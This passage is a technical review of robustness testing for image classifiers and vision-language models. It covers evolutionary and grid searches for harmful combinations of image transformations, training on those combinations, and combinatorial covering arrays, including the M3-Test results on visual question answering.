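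They searched for harmful sequences for two image classifiers, a face detector, and a model that labels every pixel of a street scene. The face detector is much like a classifier here because every photograph contains one face, which it either finds or misses. The table gives accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the number of configurations measured.

| Task | Steps | Clean | Lowest by random search | Lowest by evolution |
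|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 3 | 99.3 | 16.0 (10,000) | 12.2 (6,000) |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 5 | 94.6 | 72.4 (1,000) | 56.5 (3,030) |
| Face detection | 3 | 87.8 | 78.9 (15,000) | 70.5 (6,060) |
| Face detection | 5 | 87.8 | 51.6 (15,000) | 17.4 (6,060) |
| Street scenes (pixel labels) | 5 | 86.2 | 45.8 (500) | 31.1 (1,530) |

For digits, 12% accuracy is barely better than guessing, which would get about 10% right. Inverting the images, a weakness other researchers had already found, left accuracy at 44%.

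Evolution found a lower accuracy than random search in every row. On CIFAR-10 and street scenes, it measured three times as many configurations, so part of its lead may come from the extra measurements. On digits and faces, it measured fewer configurations than random search and still found sequences that lowered accuracy more, which is better evidence that the method itself helps.

The evolutionary results also vary a lot, even though each is the best of several runs (six for digits and faces, three for the other two tasks). The CIFAR-10 figure has a spread of ±14.9 points across three separately trained networks, compared with ±2.6 for random search. The five-step figure for faces has a spread of ±13.4 across four sets of photographs, compared with ±1.4 for random search. Because random search varies so little, the networks and photograph sets seem about equally vulnerable, and much of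 the variation in the evolutionary results is probably luck.

A tester should therefore run an evolutionary search several times from different starting points. One run that finds nothing alarming is weak evidence of safety, because the lowest accuracy found is only an upper limit on the true minimum for those images. (Choosing the lowest of thousands of results also tends to overstate how badly the classifier would do on new images.)

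Volpi and Murino do not report accuracy under each individual step of the sequences they found, so some of the failures may come mostly from one step, such as a strong colour shift. Checking this takes little computation, since even a five-step sequence has only 30 shorter versions, compared with the thousand or more configurations measured in a search.

For faces, going from three steps to five lowered the worst accuracy found from 70.5% to 17.4%. Longer sequences can combine more kinds of change, but they can also repeat one change until it goes well past the limit for a single step. The list limits each contrast change to a factor between 0.6 and 1.4, yet five steps of × 0.6 leave only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the original contrast. Volpi and Murino noticed that the detector tended to fail when facial features such as the nose had faded or disappeared, so a person would probably also struggle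 to see some of the faces it missed.

### Training on the harmful sequences

Once a search has found a harmful sequence, the classifier can be trained on images altered in that way. Volpi and Murino begin with ordinary training, search for the worst sequence, add it to a collection, and continue training on images altered by sequences drawn from the collection. They repeat this search and training 100 times for both digits and CIFAR-10. Each search tests only 100 configurations with random search or 110 with evolution, using 1,000 or 2,000 training images.

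For comparison, they also trained classifiers on random sequences from the same list, without any search. The table gives, in per cent, clean accuracy and the lowest average accuracy that either search method found after training.

| Training | Digits, clean | Digits, lowest | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3 | 12.2 | 94.6 | 56.5 |
| Random sequences | 99.3 | 92.7 | 94.4 | 86.2 |
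| Sequences from random search | 99.2 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 86.7 |
| Sequences from evolution | 99.3 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 91.3 |

Most of the improvement comes simply from training on altered images. On CIFAR-10, training on random sequences raised the lowest accuracy by about 30 points, evolved sequences added another five, and sequences from random search added almost nothing. None of the methods noticeably reduced accuracy on unaltered images in these two tasks.

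The training also helped with images from other sources, though not enough to make the classifiers reliable on them. After training on MNIST alone, the digit classifier correctly classified 36.5% of house numbers in street photographs. This rose to 39.5% with random sequences and 48.9% with evolved ones. The CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on STL, a different collection of photographs with mostly the same classes, rose from 46.6% to 50.3% with random sequences and 53.4% with evolved ones.

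After retraining, the tester has to search again. Suppose accuracy is 40% under sequence A and 55% under sequence B, and training on A raises these to 90% and 60%. A tester who reruns only A will report 90%, although B is now the worst sequence and the classifier still gets 40% of the images wrong under B. Training can also lower accuracy under a sequence that used to be harmless.

Volpi and Murino therefore search for harmful sequences after every round of training and test the finished classifiers with new searches. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy found by evolutionary search was 16 points below the lowest found by random search. After training on evolved sequences, the two methods found almost the same minimum, 91.3% and 91.5%. This suggests that few severe weaknesses remained for evolutionary search to find, at least among sequences built from the same list of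 transformations. The list doesn't include rotation, so the result doesn't show how well the classifiers handle tilted photographs.

### Keeping the images recognisable

The objective rewards any sequence that lowers accuracy, including one that turns every photograph into a grey rectangle. Volpi and Murino acknowledge this problem, but they rely on mild levels and short sequences to keep the images recognisable and leave an explicit constraint to future work. Arif and colleagues found in *TESTNAV* that searching for accuracy loss alone often leads to images that no longer resemble the originals.

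One remedy is a fixed cutoff. *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (2025) describes a genetic search over combinations of transformations for models that label the pixels of an image. The search rejects transformations that push the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of pixel differences, below 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 25 on the scale from 0 to 255. This cutoff is easy to apply but works poorly for geometric transformations, because shifting a detailed photograph by a few pixels can change many pixel values without making the picture harder to recognise.

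Otte, Yang and Oswan (2024), in *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition*, limited the strength of each transformation before the search began. They tested a network that marks railway tracks in photographs taken from the front of a train. For each parameter of each transformation, such as the density of rain, they tried a range of values on the whole dataset and set the limit where the network's average score fell by about 1%. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true track areas, divided by the total area they cover together.

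The search then chose six of 12 transformations, their order and their strengths. The 12 included geometric transformations (zoom and affine maps), blur, noise, rain, fog and snow. No transformation could occur twice, which prevented repeated steps from exceeding a limit. There are 665,280 ordered choices of six from 12, not counting the strengths, many of which vary continuously. Otte and colleagues used differential evolution, which forms new candidates from the differences between existing ones.

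They also divided the 8,500 photographs into 30 clusters of similar images and searched for one sequence per cluster, using up to 5,000 trials for each. A sequence that badly affects night scenes may have little effect on sunny fields, so its average effect over both could look mild. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.65 for photographs taken at night or in tunnels and by 0.42 for city streets, but by only 0.08 for yellow fields. In one cluster of snowy scenes with a windscreen wiper in view, it fell by 0.44 under blur, noise, an affine map, zoom, rain and padding, applied in that order.

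These drops are much larger than the 1% limits might suggest, but they don't prove that the transformations interact. The limits apply to averages over all 8,500 photographs, and one change may do far more harm to dark images than to the rest. Each limit also covers only one parameter, and rain alone has six. The researchers had to switch off brightness changes for five clusters to avoid trivial failures, so even limits based on measured effects did not keep every image usable.

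The approach would also work for classifiers, and would be simpler there because a photograph of a beagle usually keeps its label after a small rotation or shift. When a transformation moves railway tracks, the correct answer moves with them. The approach is slow, however, and took about 20 hours for a cluster of 300 photographs on one graphics processor, at roughly 20 images a second.

### Geometric changes and newer classifiers

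The networks that Volpi and Murino tested are old and small by current standards, so their accuracies don't show how a classifier released in 2026 would do. Volpi and Murino's method doesn't depend on the type of network, but no one seems to have published a search that looks for the most harmful combination across a whole dataset, includes geometric transformations, and tests a current image classifier.

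Recent studies each answer part of this question. Arif and colleagues included zoom and shear when they measured every combination for TestifAI's digit task, but the classifier was LeNet-5, a design from the 1990s. Measuring every combination also becomes impractical with many more transformations. In *TESTNAV*, Arif and colleagues search across a whole test set and use a larger, more recent network, CaiT-S36, but they leave out geometric transformations.

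*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) also applies each candidate change to every image in a representative set. It tests a model that steers a robot and scores each change by how far the model's outputs move on average. For a classifier, the score would instead be the share of images it mislabels.

Geometric searches on newer models tend to treat each image separately. *IGAff* (2025) combines affine transformations with a genetic algorithm to attack image classifiers. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) evolves small rotations, shifts and other changes for each of 30 underwater photographs. Neither directly gives one configuration of transformations that lowers accuracy across a dataset.

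Adding geometric transformations to a search across a dataset would take little new code, because selection, crossover and mutation would work as before. With 20 levels each of rotation, horizontal shift, vertical shift and scaling, the list would grow from 211 pairs to 291, and the number of three-step sequences would grow from 9.4 million to 24.6 million. The tester should forbid repeated transformations, since three rotations of 15 degrees add up to 45, and should check that shifts and enlargements do not push the object out of the frame.

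The computation would also be manageable for many classifiers. Three evolutionary runs that each test 1,000 configurations on 1,000 images take three million classifications. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is precise enough to guide the search. The tester can then measure the few most harmful configurations on a larger set of images that the search did not use.

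## What does searching image by image add, and does order matter?

Searching for the worst case on each image separately finds many more errors than searching for one configuration that harms a whole dataset. It also fits the case of an attacker, who only needs to fool the classifier on the image at hand.

### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. That is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet. They searched these ranges in three ways:

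- Grid search tries all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts.
- Random search draws ten settings and keeps the worst.
- Gradient search starts from a random setting and takes 200 small steps. Each step changes the angle and shifts in the direction that most increases the loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of ordinarily trained classifiers under each search.

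| Search for each image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random setting | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of ten random settings | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid, shifts only | 89.8 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Grid, rotations only | 71.0 | 24.7 | 45.0 |
| Grid, both | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as one random setting. A gradient gives only the slope at the current setting, so following it tends to lead to a nearby peak in the loss. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks, and on MNIST also wide flat areas with no slope to follow. (Such problems are called non-convex.) The angles at which a classifier misreads an image also fall into separate ranges. For example, it might misread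 a photograph at 12 degrees, read it correctly at 15 and misread it again at 20.

A grid doesn't have this problem, but the number of classifications grows quickly as parameters are added. With 775 settings per image, 10,000 images take 7.75 million classifications, or about 13 minutes at 10,000 a second. Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, adds three parameters: shear, horizontal scale and vertical scale. With only five values for each, the grid would grow to 96,875 settings per image, and the same test would take about 27 hours. Even the 775-setting grid is coarse. On ImageNet, its neighbouring shifts are 12 pixels apart, so a finer grid could find more errors.

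With six parameters, a few random draws can be enough to make a classifier fail on almost every image. Barbany Mayor's digit classifier got 98.9% of clean images right, but only 0.16% under the worst of ten random draws and none under the worst of 100. A score that can't fall any further is useless for comparing classifiers. With three parameters, ten random draws reduced accuracy to 27%, while a simple evolutionary search reduced it only to 38%, whether it ran for 10 steps or 100. Barbany Mayor suggests that the most harmful settings lie near the ends of the parameter ranges, which this evolutionary method rarely reached.

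The MNIST column in the table also shows that rotation and shift cause more failures together than separately. Shifts alone made the classifier fail on 9.5% of the images, and rotations alone on 28.3%. Even if these two groups don't overlap, the classifier stayed correct on 61.5% of all images in both searches. It stayed correct on only 26% in the combined search, so at least 35% of the images fail only when a rotation and a shift occur together. The accuracies for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet aren't enough to determine how many such images there are.

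Rotations and shifts can push part of a picture out of the frame, which might explain some of the errors. To check, Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on images with a black border wide enough to keep every pixel in view. Grid search still lowered accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

### Adding colour changes

Hsiung and colleagues search over five changes: hue anywhere on the colour wheel, saturation and contrast multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3, brightness raised or lowered by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and rotation by up to 10 degrees. Some of their tests add a sixth, pixel noise that the search computes for each image.

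The search adjusts one transformation at a time. It starts from a random value, uses the gradient to determine whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss, and moves the value a fixed distance in that direction. If the new value is out of range, the search resets it to the nearest limit. After ten steps, it goes on to the next transformation, working on the image as altered so far. Adjusting all five values at once harmed the classifier less.

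Gradients worked better here than they did for Engstrom and colleagues. For one fixed order of the five changes, the gradient search broke more images than a grid did, with much less computation. The two results are compatible because a grid grows quickly with the number of changes. With ten values for each of five changes, it has 100,000 settings per image, while five gradient searches from different starting points take 250 steps in total. The rotations here were also smaller than in the earlier work, and there were no shifts. A grid is a good choice for two or three parameters, but with five it has to be either very coarse or very slow. Unlike a grid, gradient search needs access to the classifier's internals.

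Many images also fail only when the five changes are combined. Among the CIFAR-10 images that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified correctly, searching over hue alone caused errors on 14.4%, rotation 8.0%, brightness 3.3%, contrast 1.6% and saturation 1.4%. Together, the single changes caused errors on at most 28.7% of the images, while the strongest combined search caused errors on 53.6%. At least 24.9% therefore failed in the combined search but in none of the single-change searches. The share that only a combination can make fail may be somewhat lower, because the combined search made more attempts per image and a longer search over single changes might have found a few more failures.

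### Does the order matter?

Five changes can be applied in 120 orders. A gradient can't choose between them directly, because an order can't be changed by a small amount. Hsiung and colleagues instead use a table of weights with one row for each position in the sequence and one column for each change. If the first row gives rotation 0.7 and darkening 0.3, the software blends 70% of the rotated picture with 30% of the darkened one, then applies the second row to the result. The gradient of the loss shows which weights to raise. After each update, the software rescales the table so that every row and column adds up to 1, then takes the order from the largest weights. It uses the blended picture only to choose the order, and applies the changes to the real test image one by one.

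The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, that the five changes left when the order was random and when the software chose it.

| Classifier | Random order | Chosen order |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 59.7 | 44.2 |
| WideResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 46.0 | 29.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 31.2 | 20.6 |

Choosing the order lowered accuracy by a further 11 to 16 points, but order alone may account for much less. The search picks new levels for every order it tries, so the two columns differ in levels as well as order.

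The arithmetic also suggests that order often matters little at these strengths. At the strongest settings allowed, adding 0.2 to a pixel value before multiplying it by 1.3, rather than after, raises the result by only 0.06, or about 15 on the scale from 0 to 255, ignoring clipping. Swapping a rotation and a colour change makes even less difference, because the rotation moves pixels while the colour change alters their values. The main difference is in the empty corners left by the rotation, which stay black if the brightening comes first and turn grey if it comes last. Chen, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*, combined colour changes with affine maps and found that both orders gave similar results.

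Choosing an order also takes more computation. In *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023) ran Hsiung and colleagues' search on five CIFAR-10 classifiers. Accuracy was 43–53% with a fixed order and 19–28% with a chosen order, but choosing the order took about 8 to 11 times as long. Some of the additional errors may come from the additional attempts.

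Order matters when one of the steps is pixel noise designed for the image. Hsiung and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier trained to resist such noise, pairing the noise with each of the five changes in turn. The search made the classifier fail on 3 to 9 percentage points more images when the noise came last, probably because a later rotation or contrast change weakens noise designed for the unchanged image.

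To measure the effect of order by itself, a tester should keep the levels fixed and run the same images through every order.

### What training on combinations gains and costs

Hsiung and colleagues also trained classifiers on the altered images their search produced with all five changes and pixel noise. They started from a classifier already trained to resist pixel noise. The table gives ResNet-50's percentage accuracy on clean images and under the five changes in a chosen order.

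| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, five changes | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, five changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 44.2 | 76.1 | 20.6 |
| Pixel noise only | 87.0 | 21.3 | 62.4 | 9.0 |
| All six changes | 82.3 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 38.9 |

Compared with ordinary training, training on all six changes raised accuracy under the five changes by 22 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 13 and 16 points. Training on pixel noise alone produced most of that drop, and also made the classifiers much worse at handling the five changes. The table doesn't show how much accuracy on clean images would drop after training on the five changes without pixel noise.

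Choosing the order during training raised accuracy under the five changes on CIFAR-10 only from 66.0% to 66.6%, and it increased training time on eight GPUs from 16 to 28 hours.

Training on rotations and shifts reduced clean accuracy much less. Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random settings for each training image and trained on the worst of them, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. Accuracy under grid search rose from 2.8% to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.4% to 52.8% on ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by about one point on CIFAR-10 and didn't fall on ImageNet.

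Training against very different kinds of change at once is harder. Chen and colleagues first mirrored an image, rotated it by 90 degrees or left it unchanged, then used gradients to find a small affine map and colour change that together fooled the classifier. Classifiers retrained on several kinds of altered image never did as well on any one kind as a classifier retrained on that kind alone.

*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) explains this trade-off geometrically. To tell two classes apart, a classifier has to respond to certain differences in pixel values, some of which may be differences in colour. If training makes it ignore colour, it has to respond more strongly to the remaining differences. Suppose the direction that separates the classes has length 1, with a part of length 0.6 along colour changes and a part of length 0.8 at right angles to them. A classifier that ignores the colour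 part has to respond 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as strongly, which makes it about 25% more sensitive to small pixel noise.

Xie and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, show that the trade-off can be large. A classifier trained with one existing method had 25.5% accuracy under pixel noise but only 2.9% under colour changes, while another method gave 4.7% and 30.3%. TaFD, which sends images to different parts of the network according to their frequency patterns, reaches 13.6% and 37.4%. But they apply the two kinds of change separately, so these figures don't measure accuracy when an image has both.

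Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, combine blur, a patch that covers part of the image, a smooth distortion and pixel noise on 512 photographs of traffic signs, choosing the details for each image. Accuracy falls from 95.1% to 12.7%. Their defence uses an image generator to estimate the clean picture and the changes made to it, and raises accuracy to 54.5%. They made each change weaker in the combination than in their tests of single changes, where distortion alone cut accuracy to 1.6%, so the results can't show whether the changes interact.

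Both recent studies use 32-by-32-pixel images and fairly small networks. They show that combinations chosen for each image are still an unsolved problem for such classifiers, but provide little evidence about the strongest classifiers of 2026.

### From separate worst cases to one shared configuration

A low score in any of these tests could come from a different harmful setting for each image. For rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, applying the grid's single worst setting to every image would give an accuracy somewhere between 2.8% and about 61%. The lower bound is the share of images classified correctly under every setting, and the upper bound is the average accuracy over all settings, estimated from random draws. For MNIST the range is wider, from 26% to about 94%.

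A complete grid search already contains the exact answer. Its results form a table with one row for each image and 775 columns, one for each setting. Each row gives the worst case for that image, and each column gives the accuracy when every image gets the same setting. Engstrom and colleagues analysed the rows and found that most images fail under only a small share of the settings, though a substantial minority fail under a fifth or more. They don't report the accuracy for each column, but a tester can calculate it by keeping every result and not letting the software stop at the first error for each image.

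Random and gradient searches leave most of this table empty, so the tester has to pool the harmful settings they find. Suppose a search over rotations and shifts finds a harmful setting for 900 of 1,000 images. The tester divides the angles into six ranges of 10 degrees, and the horizontal and vertical shifts into three ranges each, which makes 54 groups. An even spread would put about 17 settings in each group. If 240 of the 900 combine a rotation of 20 to 30 degrees with a shift to the left and almost no vertical shift, a rotation of 25 degrees with a shift of 2 pixels to the left is a good candidate for a failure mode.

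The tester now measures accuracy on 1,000 new images under this exact configuration, under the rotation alone and under the shift alone. Suppose accuracy is 85% under the rotation alone and 93% under the shift alone. If it is 48% under the two together, the combination is probably a failure mode. If it is 84%, the shift adds almost nothing to the effect of the rotation, and the cluster was misleading.

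This test is still needed because the cluster's size, 240 out of 1,000, is not an error rate. Other images may also fail at 25 degrees even though their searches ended elsewhere. And an image that failed at 22 degrees may be classified correctly at 25, since the harmful angles come in separate ranges.

Pooling can also go wrong in other ways. If half the images fail at 25 degrees clockwise and half at 25 degrees anticlockwise, the average is no rotation at all, so the tester should look for clusters and not use averages. Gradient searches often end at the limits of the ranges, which can create a cluster there even if milder settings do just as much harm. With five changes, three ranges for each and 120 orders, there are 29,160 groups, far more than most testers have images. It makes sense to start with one or two changes and add others only if they make the cluster clearer. (Rule-finding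 methods can automate part of this.)

Sun and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find one sequence of changes shared by a set of 500 CIFAR-10 images, using one classifier. A change could appear more than once, with a smaller range each time. The sequence they chose was rotation, saturation, hue, saturation, contrast, rotation and brightness. It lowered accuracy on four other classifiers to 27–34%, compared with 44–53% for a fixed sequence that used each of the five changes once.

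The sequence therefore also works on images and classifiers that weren't used to find it. But the software chose new levels for every image, so the result doesn't identify a single configuration that works across images. Finding one would require pooling those levels, fixing one value for each step, and measuring accuracy again on new images.

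## How many combinations must be tested before a pass means anything?

The searches described so far look for failures. When a set of tests finds none, a tester deciding whether to approve a classifier still has to judge how likely the untested combinations are to be harmless. Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks, because ordinary programs also have far more combinations of settings than anyone can test.

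### Covering every pair of settings

Combinatorial testing relies on the fact that failures in ordinary programs usually depend on only a few conditions. *A Case Study on Robustness Fault Characteristics for Combinatorial Testing* (Fögen and Lichter, 2018) quotes a report about a medical ventilator that could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. The failure needed only these two conditions, so any test that met both could expose it.

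Fögen and Lichter sorted 212 failures of an insurance system by how many settings had to have particular values for the failure to occur, and compared the result with seven earlier collections of software failures. The table gives the percentage of failures that depend on at most the stated number of settings.

| Settings | Earlier collections, average | Earlier collections, range | Insurance system |
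|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 9–67 | 76 |
| 2 | 76 | 47–97 | 95 |
| 3 | 91 | 75–99 | 98 |
| 4 | 98 | 96–100 | 100 |

The US standards agency NIST, which did much of this research, calls the pattern the interaction rule. NIST has not seen a failure that involved more than six factors. If no failure of a program needs more than t factors, testers can trigger every failure with a t-way covering array, which is a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes 4-way to 6-way arrays as "effectively exhaustive", but adds that they do not guarantee finding every defect.

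Four transformations at three levels each (0, 1 and 2) give 3⁴ = 81 configurations. The nine below form a 2-way, or pairwise, covering array.

| Test | Rotation | Brightness | Blur | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

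From top to bottom, the blur and noise levels in the last two columns are 00, 12, 21, 11, 20, 02, 22, 01 and 10. Each of the nine possible pairs occurs exactly once, and the same is true of the other five pairs of columns. No smaller array could cover every pair, because two factors with three values each have nine pairs of values, and each test contains only one of them.

The size of an array grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ · log n, where v is the number of values per factor, n is the number of factors, and t is the number of factors in each combination the array must cover. Going from 10 transformations to 100 therefore only about doubles the size of a pairwise array (t = 2), but doubling the number of values per transformation makes it about four times as large. NIST advises keeping the number of values per factor below about ten.

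Each of the nine tests covers six pairs, which saves work but makes the results harder to interpret. Every test except test 1, the clean image, applies three transformations. If test 5 fails, the cause could be one, two or all three of them, and the tester has to run six shorter versions of the test to find out. One severe transformation can also hide the effects of the others. If blur at level 2 always causes an error by itself, tests 3, 5 and 7 provide no information about the other transformations in them. Fögen and Lichter describe the same problem in ordinary software, where a program that rejects one invalid value never processes the rest.

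A pass is also weak evidence against failures that occur only when three transformations are combined, because the nine tests contain only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three levels.

### Arrays of image transformations

In *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues used pairwise arrays to test three networks that steer a car from camera images. They used 19 photographs and seven transformations (blur, brightness, contrast, rotation, scaling, shear and translation), with ten values for each transformation.

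They first applied all 70 changes separately to each photograph. To avoid invalid images, they kept only the changes that moved every network's output by at most 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, which corresponds to 2.5 degrees of steering. They then built an array for each photograph from the remaining values. Many of these arrays had 121 tests, or 11 × 11, which suggests that two of the transformations often kept all ten values and had "off" as an eleventh option.

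For one photograph, 29 of the 121 tests moved the Autumn network's output too far, and 95 moved the Chauffeur network's output too far. A third network, Rambo, passed every test on eight of the 19 photographs at the 0.1 limit.

Every change had passed by itself, so these failures come from combinations of changes. But the same filter discards every change that causes a failure by itself. It rejected rotations by 24 and 27 degrees on every photograph, so none of the arrays include them. A tester who uses this method should also report the rejected changes, because they may be the model's most serious weaknesses.

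A steering model can also fail under a combination of transformations that don't interact. Two changes that each move the output by 0.08 can together move it by 0.16, which is over the limit. Although the arrays are pairwise, one test can combine up to seven transformations. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that the interaction rule also applies to neural networks, but they did not work out how many transformations each failure needed, so their results don't test this.

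Shifting or rotating a road scene can change the correct steering angle, so the study also used a second criterion, which counts a test as a failure if the three networks' outputs differ by more than a set limit. With a limit of 0.1, more than 90% of the tests failed on 12 of the 19 photographs. This is weak evidence that the transformations made the outputs worse, because the outputs were already 0.21 apart on the one unaltered photograph for which the study reports them.

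In a follow-up, *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues compared their arrays with DeepTest, using equal numbers of tests. On almost every photograph, the arrays achieved higher neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's internal units that the tests activate. But the study doesn't compare how many failures the two methods found, and it leaves a comparison with random testing to future work.

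In *DCT*, Wang, Ge and colleagues tested image classifiers by combining two to five kinds of transformation at random. They counted an error when networks that had agreed on the original image gave different labels to the transformed one. Across six networks for digits and ImageNet photographs, combining five kinds produced 2.6 to 4.7 times as many error-revealing images as combining two. Some of the extra errors may occur because the images are more damaged, and the counts don't show how many of the failures needed all five changes.

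Other researchers build arrays from properties of the scene. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020) describes a street scene by ten features, such as time of day, fog and the type of road user. Excluding impossible combinations leaves 9,216. Covering all pairs of feature values takes 21 scenes, all triples 73 and all combinations of four 210. Random sets of 21 scenes missed about 28 of the 321 pairs on average, and even sets of 50 missed about three. These figures measure how well a dataset covers the features, not how many failures it exposes.

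*Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) presents CIT4DNN, a method that needs no list of features. An image generator learns to describe each image by a few numbers (nine for handwritten digits). The method divides the range of each number into 20 intervals, builds a 3-way array over the intervals, and generates a new image for each test. Two digit classifiers disagreed on 768 of 14,658 ordinary images (5%) and on 3,145 of 16,073 images from rare regions of the generator's range (20%). For clothing, the share rose only from 24% to 27%. The generator's numbers don't correspond to named changes such as "rotated and dark", so a tester still has to work out what the failures have in common. A disagreement may also mean that the generated image is ambiguous.

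### Why one test per pair promises less for a neural network

The ventilator's failure comes from its design and doesn't depend on the patient, so one test with the right pair of values can stand in for all the others. In a classifier, the effect of a pair also depends on the image. In the earlier example, a rotation and a darkening together lowered "stop sign" by 13 points, more than its lead of 10. In a clearer photograph where it leads by 20 points, the same changes don't make the classifier fail. An array tested on the clearer photograph would cover this pair but miss the failure.

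There is also no obvious upper limit on how many transformations a failure needs. If the correct class leads by 10 points and four changes each reduce that lead by 3, every triple passes and only the combination of all four fails. The interaction rule came from bug reports and recall data for ordinary software, where researchers counted how many factors triggered each failure. No comparable collection of failures seems to exist for image classifiers. In *TestifAI*, Arif and colleagues also argue that covering arrays rely on the assumption that most failures need few factors, and do not predict how a model will behave under the combinations they leave out. Their method tries to make those predictions.

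Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, add that learned models' failures are not always reproducible, so testing a combination once may not be enough. They also show that coverage can still be informative. They trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and described each image by four properties, including the digit and how much ink it contains. They rotated these images and 1,000 the classifier had not seen, and called a rotated image "covered" if every pair of its property values also occurred in the upright training images.

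| Rotation | Accuracy on covered images (%) | Accuracy on other images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96 | 81 |
| 30° | 76 | 51 |
| 45° | 49 | 18 |
| 60° | 31 | 10 |

At every angle, the classifier did much better on images whose pairs of properties had all appeared in its training data. But at 45 degrees it still misclassified half of these images.

### Counting what a passed set of tests misses

Measuring how many failures a small set of tests misses requires running all the combinations at least once. In November 2026, Wan and Wang's *M3-Test* did this for visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about an image.

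Wan and Wang used five image changes (blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast) and five changes to the question (typing errors, neighbouring keys, characters that scanning software confuses, spacing or punctuation, and capital letters), each at four strengths. This gives 20 altered images and 20 altered questions for each original, or 40 single tests and 20 × 20 = 400 joint tests. They ran all of these, plus the clean version, on 1,500 questions with four models, for a total of about 2.6 million answers.

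In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answers "Black" when the image is slightly blurred, and again when the question contains a few confused characters. With both changes, it answers "Brown".

The table covers only questions that a model answered correctly in the clean version and in all 40 single tests. The last column covers those that also passed the 25 joint tests with both changes at maximum strength, and gives the share that failed at least one of the remaining tests.

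| Model | Questions that passed all singles | Failed a joint test (%) | Failed after passing the 25 strongest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61.4 | 42.3 |
| LLaVA | 550 | 21.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 28.7 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 25.8 | 11.4 |

On questions where Qwen2.5-VL passed every test of an individual transformation, it failed only 0.5% of the tests of combined transformations. If those failures had been spread at random, about 87% of the questions would have had at least one. Only 29% did, and those averaged seven failures each. Some questions are therefore much more fragile than others, which the average failure rate doesn't show.

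Wan and Wang use two measures to judge a smaller set of tests. Call a question "affected" if it passes every single test but fails at least one of the 400 joint tests. Then

discovery = affected questions that the set catches / all affected questions
residual failure = affected questions that pass the set / all questions that pass the set

For Qwen2.5-VL, 155 of the 540 questions are affected. The 25 strongest tests catch 92 of them, so discovery is 92/155 = 59%. The other 448 questions pass, including the 63 affected ones that the tests missed, so residual failure is 63/448 = 14%. Discovery is useful for comparing sets of tests, while the person who approves the model can use residual failure to judge how far to trust a pass. Even after 100 joint tests, each applying both changes at the same strength, residual failure was 8% for Qwen2.5-VL and 7% for Qwen3-VL.

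A question can pass the strongest tests and fail milder ones, partly because a stronger test may make a different change rather than a larger version of the same one. The software may brighten an image at level 3 and darken it at level 4, and it may put typing errors in different words at each level. A test suite that only darkened images, by increasing amounts, might have fewer of these cases.

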